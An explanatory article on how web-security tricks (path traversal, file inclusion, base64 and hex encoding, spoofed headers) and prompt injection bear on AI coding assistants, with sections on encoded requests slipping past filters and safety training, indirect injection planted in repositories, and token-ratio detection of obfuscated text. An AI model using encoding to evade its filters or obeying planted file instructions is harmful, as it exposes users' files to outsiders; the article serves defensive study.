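# Local file inclusion, encoded input and spoofed file headers tried against AI coding assistants

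## What are these tricks, and which part of a coding assistant could they affect?

A coding assistant is a language model, with its surrounding software, that writes or edits code and may read files and run commands. It should work inside a workspace, the project folder its user has opened. People who are testing these assistants, or are just curious about them, often try tricks from web security. They type the path of a file outside the workspace, write a request in base64 or hexadecimal instead of plain words, or supply a file whose opening bytes falsely mark it as an image.

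These tricks are all old, and each exploits a particular mistake in ordinary software. A coding assistant contains plenty of ordinary software, but it also contains a language model, which processes text very differently and has its own weaknesses. Whether a trick can do harm therefore depends mostly on which part of the assistant it reaches.

### Path traversal and local file inclusion

The textbook case is a web page that builds a file path from something the visitor sent. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Its entry *CWE-22* gives the example of a social network that keeps each member's profile in a separate file, all in one folder. When a visitor asks for "alice", the program adds a slash and "alice" to the folder's path and opens the file at that address. The programmer expected names like "alice" and "bob" and never checked that visitors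 send only names. But file systems also have a short notation for "the folder above this one". A visitor can send several of those in a row, followed by the location of some other file, and the program will add them to the folder's path just as it did with "alice". The operating system follows that path out of the profiles folder, and the page displays whatever file is there. In MITRE's example, that is the machine's password file.

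This is path traversal, which means using a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. The path can go up one folder at a time, as here, or give the file's full location from the top of the disk. It can also pass through a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another file or folder.

Local file inclusion means making a program load a file from its own machine that the requester should not control or see. MITRE's *CWE-98* describes it in PHP, a programming language common on web servers. PHP has a command that loads a second file into the running program and executes any PHP code in it. In MITRE's example, a faulty page builds a file path from a module name in the visitor's request, then uses this command to load the file. If an attacker has already put code in a file on that server, they can make the page run it.

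Path traversal concerns where a path leads, while file inclusion concerns what the program does with the file it finds there. They often occur together. MITRE notes that people tend to speak of local file inclusion when the attacker controls only the last part of the path and so has to climb out of a folder first. But a traversal flaw is not inclusion if it only lets someone overwrite or delete a file that no program ever loads. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, uses "local file inclusion" more loosely. Its *Testing for Local File Inclusion* includes cases where the program may only display a file's contents. This looser sense usually fits a coding assistant better, because a file-reading tool returns text and does not execute it.

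Both flaws still occur. GCVE's *CWE-22*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 15,910 records of path traversal in autumn 2026. MITRE calls the weakness "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning software but gives no figure to support this.

Web programmers can prevent local file inclusion by having a page accept only certain numbers, such as 1 for the inbox and 2 for the profile, instead of file paths. A coding assistant can hardly work that way, because its job is to open files that nobody listed in advance. It has to accept paths and check them. The same path can be written in many ways, so MITRE advises programmers to convert each path to its canonical form, the single standard form shared by all spellings of the same path or text, before checking it.

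### Encodings, file signatures and prompt injection

An encoding is a reversible way of rewriting data that needs no secret key. People usually encode data to send it through systems that accept only a limited set of plain characters. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the standard versions.

A computer stores the word "hello" as five bytes, one for each letter. Hexadecimal writes each byte as two characters from a set of sixteen, which gives 68 65 6c 6c 6f. Base64 takes three bytes, or 24 bits, at a time, splits them into four groups of six, and looks up each group in a table of 64 characters. The first six bits of "hello" are 011010, which is the number 26, and entry 26 in the table is a lowercase "a". The letters "hel" become aGVs. The remaining "lo" has only 16 bits, so the encoder adds two zeros to complete the third group and puts an equals sign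 in the empty fourth place. The full result is aGVsbG8=.

Encoding changes the visible characters, so a person skimming the text will miss the word "hello", and so will a program that searches for those letters. It is not encryption, because the table is public and anyone can use it to turn aGVsbG8= back into "hello". Josefsson warns that base encoding provides no "computational confidentiality" and gives the example of a user who publishes a record of a network exchange to illustrate an unrelated problem, without realising that it reveals an encoded password.

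A file signature, also called magic bytes or the file header, is the short run of bytes at the start of a file that many programs use to recognise its format. A PDF, for instance, normally starts with the characters %PDF. Anyone can put a signature at the front of a different kind of file or, with more effort, construct a polyglot file, which is valid in two or more formats.

In a prompt injection, a model reads text in some material and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application.

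### The path of one request

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is OpenAI's fairly detailed account of how its coding assistant Codex CLI works internally. Codex CLI runs on the user's computer and sends text to a model elsewhere. Most of the account covers the harness, the ordinary program around the model that builds the model's input, carries out its tool calls and enforces permissions.

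When a user asks for, say, a diagram in the README (the text file that introduces a project), the harness puts that request at the end of a long prompt. The rest of the prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the file and network permissions, any standing instructions from the user's configuration, and the name of the current folder. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

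An input filter, which checks a request before the model answers it, would sit at about this point. Bolin doesn't describe one. Companies can build a filter as an ordinary program with a list of forbidden patterns or as a trained model. Either kind will flag some harmless inputs by mistake, and the share of harmless inputs it flags is its false positive rate.

The prompt then goes to the model as tokens, which are numbers standing for fragments of text, and the model produces more tokens. These form either a final message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is only text. In Bolin's example, it consists of the name of a tool, a command that displays the README, and the folder in which to run it. Nothing happens on the disk until the harness reads the call and runs the command. The operating system then opens the file if the user's account has permission to read it. The harness appends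 the contents to the prompt and queries the model again. A single request from the user can involve hundreds of these rounds.

An output filter may check the model's answer before the user sees it. One type, called an exchange classifier, is a trained filter that evaluates the answer together with the request that prompted it.

Project files enter the prompt after the user's message, through a tool call. A filter that checked only the user's opening message would therefore miss anything in the README. To catch it, the filter would have to run again after the tool call.

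| Part | Ordinary program or trained model | Tricks that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Ordinary program | Path traversal, if its path check is faulty |
| Input filter | Either | Encoded requests |
| Language model | Trained model | Prompt injection; encoded requests |
| File reader, shell and other tools | Ordinary programs | Path traversal; false file signatures |
| File system | Ordinary program | Symbolic links that lead out of the workspace |
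| Output filter | Either; an exchange classifier is trained | Encoded answers |

The row for tools leaves out a difference between built-in and outside tools. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach. Users can also connect tools from outside suppliers, but Bolin states that the Codex sandbox does not cover these and that they have to enforce their own limits. Two tools in the same assistant may therefore handle the same path differently.

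The middle column matters because the two kinds of part fail differently. A programmer can correct a faulty path check, but weaknesses in the model are harder to fix. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, attributes many security problems in these applications to data and instructions reaching the model through one channel. It compares this to SQL injection, in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands and data separate if they use it properly. A language model has no such separation; it predicts the next token from all the text so far. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should rely more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

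For file access at least, he seems to be right. A path check in the harness examines the path in the tool call, whatever text led the model to write it, so the check does not need to decode base64 or detect a clever request. Designers can still add filters before and after the model. This is called layered defence, which means placing several checks at different points so that an attack does not succeed just because one of them fails.

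### One path, three targets

Sending the same string to three targets shows the role of the harness most clearly. In this example, the string is a path that goes up two folders from the permitted one and names a settings file there.

The faulty profile page adds the string to its own folder path and tries to open the file at the resulting path. If the file exists and the web server's account has permission to read it, the visitor gets the contents. The page does not check whether the request should be allowed, and the same string will keep working until someone changes the program or the file.

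A chat model without tools receives the string as tokens and writes a likely continuation. There is no harness to carry out a tool call, so no file opens, whatever the string contains. The model may explain that it has no access to files, but its reply may also look as if the trick worked. Settings files and password lists have regular layouts, and a model that has learned from many of them can invent a new one with believable account names and values. A tester should confirm that the product has no tools, because a chat window looks much the same with and without them.

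A coding assistant with a file-reading tool can open the real file, but only after two steps that the web page lacks. First, the model has to produce a tool call containing that path. It may decline, or it may answer without calling the tool, in which case it can invent the file's contents just as a model in the chat window can. Then the harness has to carry out the call, and a sound path check will block it. If both steps succeed, the operating system opens the file just as it did for the web page.

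After reading the file, the web page only displays its contents, while the assistant adds them to a prompt that has no firm line between data and instructions. Any instructions in the file may therefore affect what the model does next. This isn't execution in the PHP sense, but it is somewhat closer to the original file inclusion flaw than only reading text would be.

### The user and the outsider

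Such an attempt may come from the user, typing into the chat, or from someone else. If the assistant runs on the user's own computer and under their account, the user could probably have opened the target file in a text editor. Success would show that the assistant fails to keep to its workspace, which is worth reporting, but the user would have gained nothing. If the assistant runs on a company's server, success could expose files that belong to the company or to other customers.

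The other is an outsider who cannot type into the chat at all. This person plants material in a repository, the shared store of a project's files and their history, and waits for somebody else to open it with an assistant. David C and NIST both call this indirect prompt injection. NIST's condition for it is that the attacker can alter some outside source that will enter the model's context, even though the user did not supply it directly. The text need not be visible to a person either: according to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, it is enough that the model parses it. (OWASP's definition also takes in prompts that the user types, so reports of "prompt injection" do not always involve an outsider.)

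Here the user is the victim, and the files at risk are the user's own. The outsider has a harder task in some respects. The model's reply appears on the user's screen, so the outsider needs another way to get the contents of a stolen file, perhaps through a network request or a change that the user later publishes. If the harness asks for permission to run a command, the outsider can't approve it, though the user may well do so.

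David C repeats a rule from a public discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's repository would then have only the rights its user would give the stranger. This would block many attacks, but it would also stop the assistant from doing much of what people open a repository for, such as running the project's tests on their own machine.

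## Why can encoded text pass a filter that would stop the same words in plain form?

A filter can only check the text it receives. If a later part of the system decodes that text and acts on the result, it is acting on text the filter never checked. This fault is much older than language models. It is easiest to understand on a web server, where decoding is a separate step that a programmer can inspect.

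### How a slash gets past a check

Web addresses use percent-encoding for characters that an address cannot contain or that have a special meaning in it. Each byte is written as a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits. A space is %20, so a file called "reports 2021.txt" appears in an address as reports%202021.txt. CERT/CC's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001), a notice from an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, calls decoding such addresses "a fundamental feature of HTTP servers". It adds that any byte can be encoded this way, including ordinary characters that do not need it.

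The character code for a slash is 2F in hexadecimal, so its encoded form is %2F. The percent sign is encoded as %25, so encoding %2F a second time gives %252F.

Suppose a server lets visitors fetch files from one folder by name. It rejects any name that contains a slash, because a slash would lead into a different folder. By mistake, it decodes each name twice, once before this check and once after it.

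| Name in the request | After the first decoding | Check for a slash | After the second decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes/old | notes/old | Refused | |
| notes%2Fold | notes/old | Refused | |
| notes%252Fold | notes%2Fold | Accepted | notes/old |

The check works correctly every time, but the doubly encoded name contained no slash when the check ran. MITRE's *Double Decoding of the Same Data* defines the weakness as decoding the same data twice, which can undermine any protection applied between the two decodings.

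A program can make the same kind of mistake with a single conversion if it runs the check too early. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-180*, a program accepts any path that begins with the name of a safe folder, and only then converts the path to canonical form. A path that begins with that folder's name and then goes back up a level passes the check, but its canonical form is the folder above. The repaired program converts the path before comparing it, and returns the canonical path so that later steps use the same text it checked.

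A program should therefore reduce the input to canonical form, then check it, and never decode it again. The standard for web addresses has a similar rule that programs "must not percent-encode or decode the same string more than once", as quoted by Karl, a GitHub user, in a discussion of how browsers should handle user names.

### Microsoft in 2000 and 2001, Apache in 2021

Experienced teams have released widely used software that checks input before decoding it. Microsoft announced in October 2000 that a "canonicalization error" in its web server, IIS, let visitors reach files anywhere on the drive that held the website. According to CERT/CC's *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal via extended unicode* (2000), IIS refused a path that climbed out of the web folders if it was written in plain characters, but accepted the same path in certain Unicode encodings. Unicode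 assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems, and UTF-8 is the usual way of storing those numbers. A slash has one valid spelling in UTF-8, but a carelessly written decoder will also accept longer, invalid ones. IIS decoded these spellings after it had checked the path, so the check missed the slashes.

The fix was to treat such addresses as invalid. Microsoft had already released it in August as a patch for a different flaw, and only later learned that it closed this one too. Administrators who had installed the August patch were protected without knowing it. Many other systems were evidently still vulnerable, since CERT/CC later described the flaw as "widely exploited".

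The 2001 flaw matches the table almost exactly. NSFOCUS, a security products company, discovered it, and Microsoft (2001) published the details in May. When a visitor asked to run a program on the server, IIS decoded the request, checked the result and then decoded it again unnecessarily. An attacker could use the second decoding to run operating system commands. Microsoft's patch moved the security checks after every translation step.

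In both cases, the attacker got only the rights of the account that IIS used for anonymous visitors. Those rights were enough to do serious damage on a server with default settings, but an administrator could reduce the risk considerably by restricting the account or keeping the website on a separate drive from the operating system.

Twenty years later, the developers of the Apache HTTP Server, a free web server, introduced a flaw while trying to improve how it normalises paths, which means reducing them to a standard form. MITRE's *CVE-2021-41773*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, traces the flaw to this change in version 2.4.49, which let visitors reach files outside the folders that an administrator had set up. A researcher and the security team of cPanel, which makes web hosting software, reported it on 29 September 2021. According to Apache, the corrected version 2.4.50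 came out on 4 October. Attackers were already using the flaw by then, as CISA's *Apache Releases Security Update for Apache HTTP Server* (2021), an alert from the American government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed.

*Apache httpd 2.4.50 post mortem* (2021), written by one of Apache's developers and published on the Openwall site, describes what happened next. In 2.4.49, the normaliser decoded a partly encoded "folder above" notation but did not then resolve it correctly, so it failed to refuse a path that led above the top of the site. Version 2.4.50 corrected the case that the reporters had described, but the team had not yet understood everything that the change in 2.4.49 affected, and other researchers soon found a second way through.

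This second flaw, CVE-2021-42013, combined two errors. The server accepted malformed codes, in which a percent sign was not followed by two hexadecimal digits. It also decoded some characters again while preparing the file path, after certain checks had passed. Version 2.4.51, released on 7 October, rejects malformed codes and does not decode the same character twice. If someone sends a well-formed request with double encoding, the server looks for a file whose name contains literal percent signs and doesn't find one.

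The developers considered going back to the older code but wrote more tests instead, because going back would have left a central part of the server that nobody dared to touch. According to the post-mortem, fewer servers were at risk than press reports suggested, because Apache's usual configuration denies access to the whole disk and then permits particular folders. Both flaws did harm only where an administrator had removed that setting.

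The fault still turns up in new software. In October 2026, GCVE listed a flaw in Hono, a framework for building web applications. Hono's router, the part that decides which code handles a request, compared paths in their encoded form, while the part that served files decoded them further. A visitor could use a malformed path to reach files without passing the login check. VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on software flaws, issued the record, which lists no known attacks.

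### Decoding until nothing changes

A company may want to put a filter in front of a server that it did not write and cannot easily change, and it may not know how many times the server decodes its input. The filter can then decode a copy of each request repeatedly until the text stops changing, looking for forbidden patterns at every stage. If it finds none, it passes on the original request.

A filter can decode its own copy of a request more than once to inspect it, because the rule against decoding twice applies only to the text that the server will act on. Decoding that text twice can change the meaning of a legitimate request. In an example from Openwall, 10%2526lemons becomes 10%26lemons after one decoding and 10&lemons after two. If the visitor wanted the file named 10%26lemons, a server that decoded twice would look for the wrong file.

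The method is practical because a web server uses a short, fixed list of decoders, and a programmer can find them all in the source code. The process also has to end, because decoding a percent-code turns three characters into one. Every round that changes the text shortens it by at least two characters, so a request of 100 characters can't keep changing for more than 50 rounds. A real filter would set a much lower limit, perhaps three or four rounds, and refuse anything that was still changing at that point. It would also refuse a few legitimate requests, such as a programmer's question about double encoding.

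Canonical form works for paths because the operating system determines what each path means. It resolves a path to one particular file or to none, and a program can look up the result. Two spellings are equivalent if they lead to the same file. When the target is a language model, there is no comparable authority on what an input means.

### How the fault carries over to language models

An input filter that blocks the word "hello" will let through aGVsbG8=, the same word in base64. If the model behind the filter can decode base64, the request reaches it with its meaning intact.

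A language model can learn to decode base64 without having a decoder built in. Models learn from enormous collections of web pages and source code, in which base64, hexadecimal and percent-encoding are common and often appear next to the plain text they stand for. Learning how the two correspond helps a model predict the next token in such material. Models tend to be more reliable with common encodings and short strings, and they can misread a long string while presenting the result as certain.

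A trained filter is also a model, so it may be able to decode base64. But companies often prefer a small, cheap model for this job because it has to run on every request. If the filter can decode fewer encodings than the model it protects, some encoded text can still pass.

Microsoft could move its checks to the end because each translation step on the server produced text that a program could examine. A language model, however, can decode a phrase in the same computation that produces its answer, and the decoded words may never appear as text. In that case, a filter has no decoded text to check before the model acts.

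Coding assistants can sometimes filter text after it has been decoded. If the model calls a tool to decode a string, the harness receives the plain text and can check it before adding it to the prompt. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, recommends as a general principle that systems treat decoded or transformed content as untrusted until they have classified it again. Microsoft's 2001 repair used much the same idea.

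When the model itself does the decoding, Schwarz proposes a separate step in which it may only decode the text, not act on it. A filter could then read the decoded text before the model continues. This seems sensible, but it relies on the model to decode correctly and write out everything it finds. A path normaliser does not require the same trust. Schwarz says his fuller design for such defences has yet to be tested.

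### Did safety training cover fewer forms of input?

A filter that only searches for words cannot match words encoded in base64. The model can also act as a filter, because its developers train it to refuse certain requests. It is less obvious why encoding would ever get around this training, since a model that answers an encoded request must have understood it, at least in part.

In *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed an explanation they called "mismatched generalization". A model learns to handle many languages, formats and encodings during general training on a vast range of text. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples, most of them presumably in ordinary language. The model might therefore learn to refuse a kind of request in the forms that safety training covered, but still understand and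 answer it in forms that only general training covered. In the paper's tests, leading models of the time sometimes answered encoded requests that they refused in plain words.

If Wei and his co-authors were right, a more capable model is not automatically safer. A model that cannot read an encoding cannot follow a request written in it, so each new encoding a model learns creates a vulnerability until safety training covers it. They concluded that safety measures need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that making models larger would not solve the problem.

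The models the researchers tested are now several generations old. Developers have had three years to include encoded requests in safety training, so a success against a 2023 model is not evidence that the same request would work today. The hypothesis was also hard to confirm at the time, because the researchers did not have the companies' training data and had to infer what it covered from how the models behaved.

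In August and September 2025, Schwarz, an independent researcher working alone, sent 41 kinds of test to four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a DeepSeek V3.2 model and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that he ran on his own machine. He scored how often each model worked out an intention that the input expressed only indirectly, and separately how often it then produced something that looked like an implementation. In several settings, models that scored higher on the first measure also scored higher on the second. He calls this a mismatch between how capability and safety scale.

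That is roughly what the 2023 hypothesis would predict, but it is weak support. Schwarz reports counterexamples to the pattern, and he tested only four models, not all of which were leading ones even in 2025. He also tested them in text conversations with no tools attached, so his results are little evidence of what a coding assistant's harness would have allowed. Like the 2023 researchers, he could only observe the models from outside.

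Wei and his co-authors attribute the failure to what the model learned to refuse, while Schwarz thinks the main cause is the architecture, because later stages accept an earlier stage's interpretation without checking it. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different repairs. If the problem is coverage in safety training, developers can add encoded examples and hope that the model learns to judge a request's meaning in any form. If the problem is a missing check, more training will help only so much, and the system needs a new check after decoding.

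A developer with access to the training data could learn more by adding examples in some encodings and testing the model on others. If refusals carried over to the encodings left out of training, the gap would be temporary. If they didn't, developers would have to keep adding encodings one at a time and could never cover them all.

### No list of decoders is complete

A web server decodes only the formats its programmers wrote code for, but a language model can follow an encoding that someone has just invented. A user can make up a substitution table, explain it in a few sentences and continue the conversation in it, and a capable model may well keep up. The filter's programmers could not have listed that encoding, because it did not exist when they wrote the filter.

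Decoding until nothing changes therefore cannot give the same assurance here. Having the filter try base64, hexadecimal and percent-encoding is probably worthwhile, because most people will try those. But when the text stops changing, that shows only that none of the filter's own decoders applies, not how the model will interpret the text.

Even a familiar encoding like base64 is harder to recognize than percent-encoding, because it has no marker like the percent sign. The English word "code" is valid base64 for three meaningless bytes, so a filter that decoded every string it could would garble a lot of ordinary prose. The filter has to infer which strings someone probably encoded, and statistical detection is one way to do that.

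There is also no clear boundary between encoding and ordinary language. A translated or paraphrased request can get past a filter that checks for a list of English words. No operation can reduce every wording of a request to one standard sentence the way an operating system can resolve every spelling of a path to one file. A filter for a language model therefore has to estimate meaning, and it will sometimes be wrong. Designers can also add a classifier that checks the model's answer, which may be worded more plainly than the request.

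The comparison with web servers still holds for the harness's path check. File paths have a canonical form, so the harness can convert a path to that form before checking it. Shell commands are harder to check because the shell interprets them before running them, and they may contain text that another program will decode. A harness that approves commands by their wording therefore checks one form while another runs. A sandbox avoids this problem because it acts when the command tries to open a file, after all decoding is done.

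### Why not refuse all encoded text?

Refusing long encoded strings might be reasonable for some products. A chatbot that answers questions about train times has little need for base64, so its operator could do this without annoying many customers.

Encoded text is common in programming. Git, the most widely used system for recording changes to code, identifies each change by a long hexadecimal number. Web pages can contain small images embedded as base64. Security certificates usually come as base64 text, and the files that list the exact versions of a JavaScript project's components contain a base64 checksum for nearly every component. Colours in web design are commonly written as hexadecimal codes, and spaces in web addresses need percent-encoding. An assistant that refused all encoded text could not open many ordinary projects. Most of this text would reach the model through tool calls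 during a task, so the task might fail halfway through even though the user had typed nothing encoded.

Programmers also need help with encodings. They ask why a login token won't decode, or want a function that converts a file to base64. Somebody repairing a flaw like Apache's has to read the encoded requests that trigger it and write tests that contain them. A blanket ban on encoded text would stop the assistant from helping with that repair, and an outsider could still get around it with a paraphrase.

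## How well can a filter recognise encoded text, and what does it cost programmers?

Encoded text usually breaks into more tokens than ordinary writing of the same length. A filter can measure this without decoding the text, and doing so takes almost no extra computation because the system has to convert every prompt into tokens anyway.

### How a tokeniser builds its vocabulary

A tokeniser is a program that converts text into tokens. Many use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a large collection of text, starting with single bytes. The algorithm finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens and adds it to the vocabulary as a new token. It then recounts with the new token in place, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size its developers want. GPT-4o's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens.

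Suppose the collection contains only the words "code", "codes" and "decode". The pair "de" occurs four times, more than any other, so it becomes the first new token. Two pairs then tie at three occurrences each, and the program picks "co". In the third round it joins "co" and "de" into "code". Now "code" is one token, "codes" is "code" plus "s", and "decode" is "de" plus "code".

A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of three, "code" becomes "frgh". None of the three merges applies to those letters, so the tokeniser produces four tokens instead of one.

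The same thing happens with real vocabularies. Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026) give an example in *CASHEWS* where "Hello World" takes two tokens, while the shorter "_0x50e6", the kind of name some JavaScript tools generate, takes six. (All four authors are affiliated with Socket, a security company.) The effect is also gradual. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found that the average number of characters per token fell exponentially as they replaced more characters of an English essay at random.

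Which text is unfamiliar to a tokeniser depends on the text developers used to build its vocabulary. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) points out that a tokeniser compresses a kind of text better if its training data included it. A limit that suits one tokeniser may therefore be wrong for another.

### Counting characters per token

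Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, built a filter on this effect. Both work for JFrog, which sells software security products. The filter computes one number for each prompt:

characters per token = number of characters in the text ÷ number of tokens

If the result is below a fixed threshold, the filter flags the prompt as obfuscated, meaning that someone has disguised the text.

Their example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokeniser turns it into 128 tokens, or 4.79 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher, the same number of characters needs 294 tokens, or 2.09 characters per token. The threshold for GPT-4o is 2.92, so the filter accepts the original and flags the enciphered version. The filter would flag a passage of this length only if it used at least 210 tokens, which leaves a comfortable margin for ordinary English.

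For the full test, Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets. They rewrote each prompt five ways: in binary, in base64, with a Caesar cipher, backwards, and in leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits. For each of four tokenisers, they looked for the threshold that best separated the plain prompts from the rewritten ones.

| Tokeniser | Threshold | Accuracy on all prompts | Plain prompts flagged (estimate) |
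|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | about 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | about 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | about 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | about 1.2% |

The last column is an inference, because the paper gives no false positive rates. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the filter scored 99.6% at separating plain prompts from an equal number in base64, and it scored the same with the Caesar, leetspeak and binary versions. Because the four scores are identical, nearly all the mistakes were probably in the plain prompts, which all four comparisons shared. If so, the 0.4% error rate on the combined set means a 0.8% error rate on the plain prompts.

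These are very good results for a single division, but they probably make the filter look a little better than it is. Zychlinski and Kainan chose each threshold and measured its accuracy on the same prompts. Five in six of those prompts were obfuscated, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored about 83%.

### Mixed text, other scripts and perplexity

An average over the whole prompt can hide a short encoded passage. For example, 1,000 characters of prose at 4.79 characters per token and 100 enciphered characters at 2.09 together average about 4.3, still far above the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore also propose a sliding window, which moves along the text and computes the ratio for a few neighbouring tokens at a time. They demonstrate a five-token window on one mixed passage, where the ratio drops at the encoded part, but they do not report an error rate for this method.

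Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text often has so few characters per token that the filter cannot distinguish it from a disguised English prompt. The proposed remedy is to run a second tokeniser, from the 2019 model GPT-2, whose vocabulary covers these scripts poorly. It often has to split a single Chinese character into several tokens. If a program converts each token back into text separately, every fragment appears as at least one character, so the total exceeds the original character count. For example, a three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens, which convert back into at least six characters. The two counts match for text in the Latin alphabet, so the filter can compare them to recognise the script before it applies the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan did not study disguised text within Chinese or Arabic script.

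They also compared their filter with perplexity filtering, an older method that detects odd text by flagging unusually high perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model assigns the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). For example, a text would have a perplexity of 20 if the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20.

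With three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the perplexities of plain and obfuscated prompts overlapped considerably. The two groups separated clearly once the researchers added characters per token. Binary text may show why perplexity alone did not separate them. It is strange, but it consists only of zeros, ones and spaces, so a model can guess the next token fairly easily. Perplexity also takes more computation because it requires running a model. The comparison would be stronger with a larger model and error rates for both filters.

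### From prose to repositories

The test prompts were mostly prose, including instructions about a video game and questions about ethical decisions. This is very different from the text an assistant reads when working in a repository.

A filter may not mistake well-formatted source code for encoded text. Roberts and colleagues compared ten tokenisers on eight kinds of text and found that Python code had about as many characters per token as essays, and more than the other kinds. Emoji had the fewest, almost ten times fewer for most models. The code came from one well-known machine-learning library, so messier projects could give different results.

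Other normal contents of a repository are harder for a filter to classify. Programmers often minify JavaScript before publishing it, removing spaces and shortening names so the file loads faster. They also bundle many source files into one. Some companies obfuscate harmless code to protect their intellectual property. In an example from Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, an off-the-shelf obfuscation tool turned a one-line program of 6 tokens into one of 790 without changing what it did.

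The best evidence about random-looking strings in repositories comes from secret scanners, which search code for passwords and access keys published by mistake. Rice, who maintains a scanner called Betterleaks, tested the same ratio for this purpose in *Rare Not Random*, using labelled strings from real repositories, an earlier OpenAI tokeniser and a threshold of 2.5. The ratio caught 98.6% of the real secrets, against 70.4% for entropy, the older measure of how unpredictable a string's characters are. But only 57.3% of the strings the ratio flagged were secrets. Help Net Security's *Betterleaks* describes the switch to this ratio as the scanner's most significant technical change.

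Rice's figures imply that the ratio flagged about 18,500 strings, of which roughly 10,600 were real secrets and 7,900 were not. That is useful for a secret scanner, though it needs a second check, but much worse for a filter that looks for disguised requests. A real access key is normal to find in a repository, even if it should not be there, and it is not a disguised request, so such a filter would be wrong about almost all 18,500. *Broken-Token* also uses higher thresholds than Rice. The comparison is rough because the tokenisers differ and Rice started from strings that another scanning step had already picked out as suspicious.

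The sliding window makes false alarms more likely. With GPT-4o's threshold, five neighbouring tokens trigger a flag if they cover fewer than 15 characters. A single hash, such as the number Git gives each change, would trigger a flag. So would many ordinary lines of code, since brackets, operators and one-letter variable names are often separate tokens. A larger window would raise fewer false alarms but miss more short encoded passages.

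### False positive rates on programmers' text

Nobody appears to have published a false positive rate for the characters-per-token filter on source code. Some measurements exist for prompt injection filters, which look for something different but would screen the same files.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors, partly on passages from GitHub READMEs. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on 250 harmless samples from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source code. Those detectors included DistilBERT, a small language model, and a simple statistical classifier that weighs words and word pairs. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) gives a rate for a combined set of defences on harmless text that a system had retrieved for its model.

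| Filter | Harmless text | Share flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | READMEs | 24.6% | Liu |
| ProtectAI v2 | READMEs | 9.8% | Liu |
| DistilBERT | Source code | 2.9% | Shire and Kim |
| Word-based classifier | Source code | 0.4% | Shire and Kim |
| Combined defences | Retrieved text | 5.7% | *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* |
| Characters per token | Source code | No published figure found | |

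The two figures for source code look encouraging, but 0.4% of 250 samples is one sample. DistilBERT's fairly low false positive rate also came with poor detection. It caught only 43.5% of attacks worded in programming vocabulary, while the word-based classifier caught 91.6%.

That word-based classifier did badly on another kind of text that programmers write. Shire and Kim took 872 harmless prompts from public datasets, all touching on subjects such as security, system prompts and instructions, and the classifier flagged 46% of them. They chose these prompts as a stress test, so the rate in everyday use should be lower. Still, a programmer repairing a security flaw would routinely write prompts like these. Most false positives in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* also came from text that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation of system commands.

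Formatting was a large part of the problem with READMEs. The passages that PIGuard flagged were full of HTML tables, badges and links. When Liu removed the markup, PIGuard's flagging rate fell from 24.6% to 5.6% and ProtectAI v2's fell from 9.8% to 4.2%.

A filter that rarely flags harmless prose can still flag many harmless tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool results in one simulated environment and 66.9% in another. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. Both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, however, flagged fewer than 1% of the tool results in either environment. These simulations covered office work, banking, travel and customer service, so a company that makes a coding assistant would need to repeat the test on its own tool results rather than rely on the prose prompts in *Broken-Token*.

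### Why a small error rate produces mostly false alarms

How often a flag is right depends on both the filter and how rare attacks are. Assume, for illustration, that one input in 10,000 is hostile and that the filter catches every hostile input but also flags 0.4% of harmless ones. The 0.4% figure is the lowest in the estimates for *Broken-Token*, and the rate for code is probably higher.

Among 10,000 inputs there is one hostile input, and the filter flags it. It also flags 0.4% of the other 9,999, which is about 40. Only one alarm in 41 is genuine. In general:

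false alarms per true alarm = (false positive rate × share of harmless inputs) ÷ (detection rate × share of hostile inputs)

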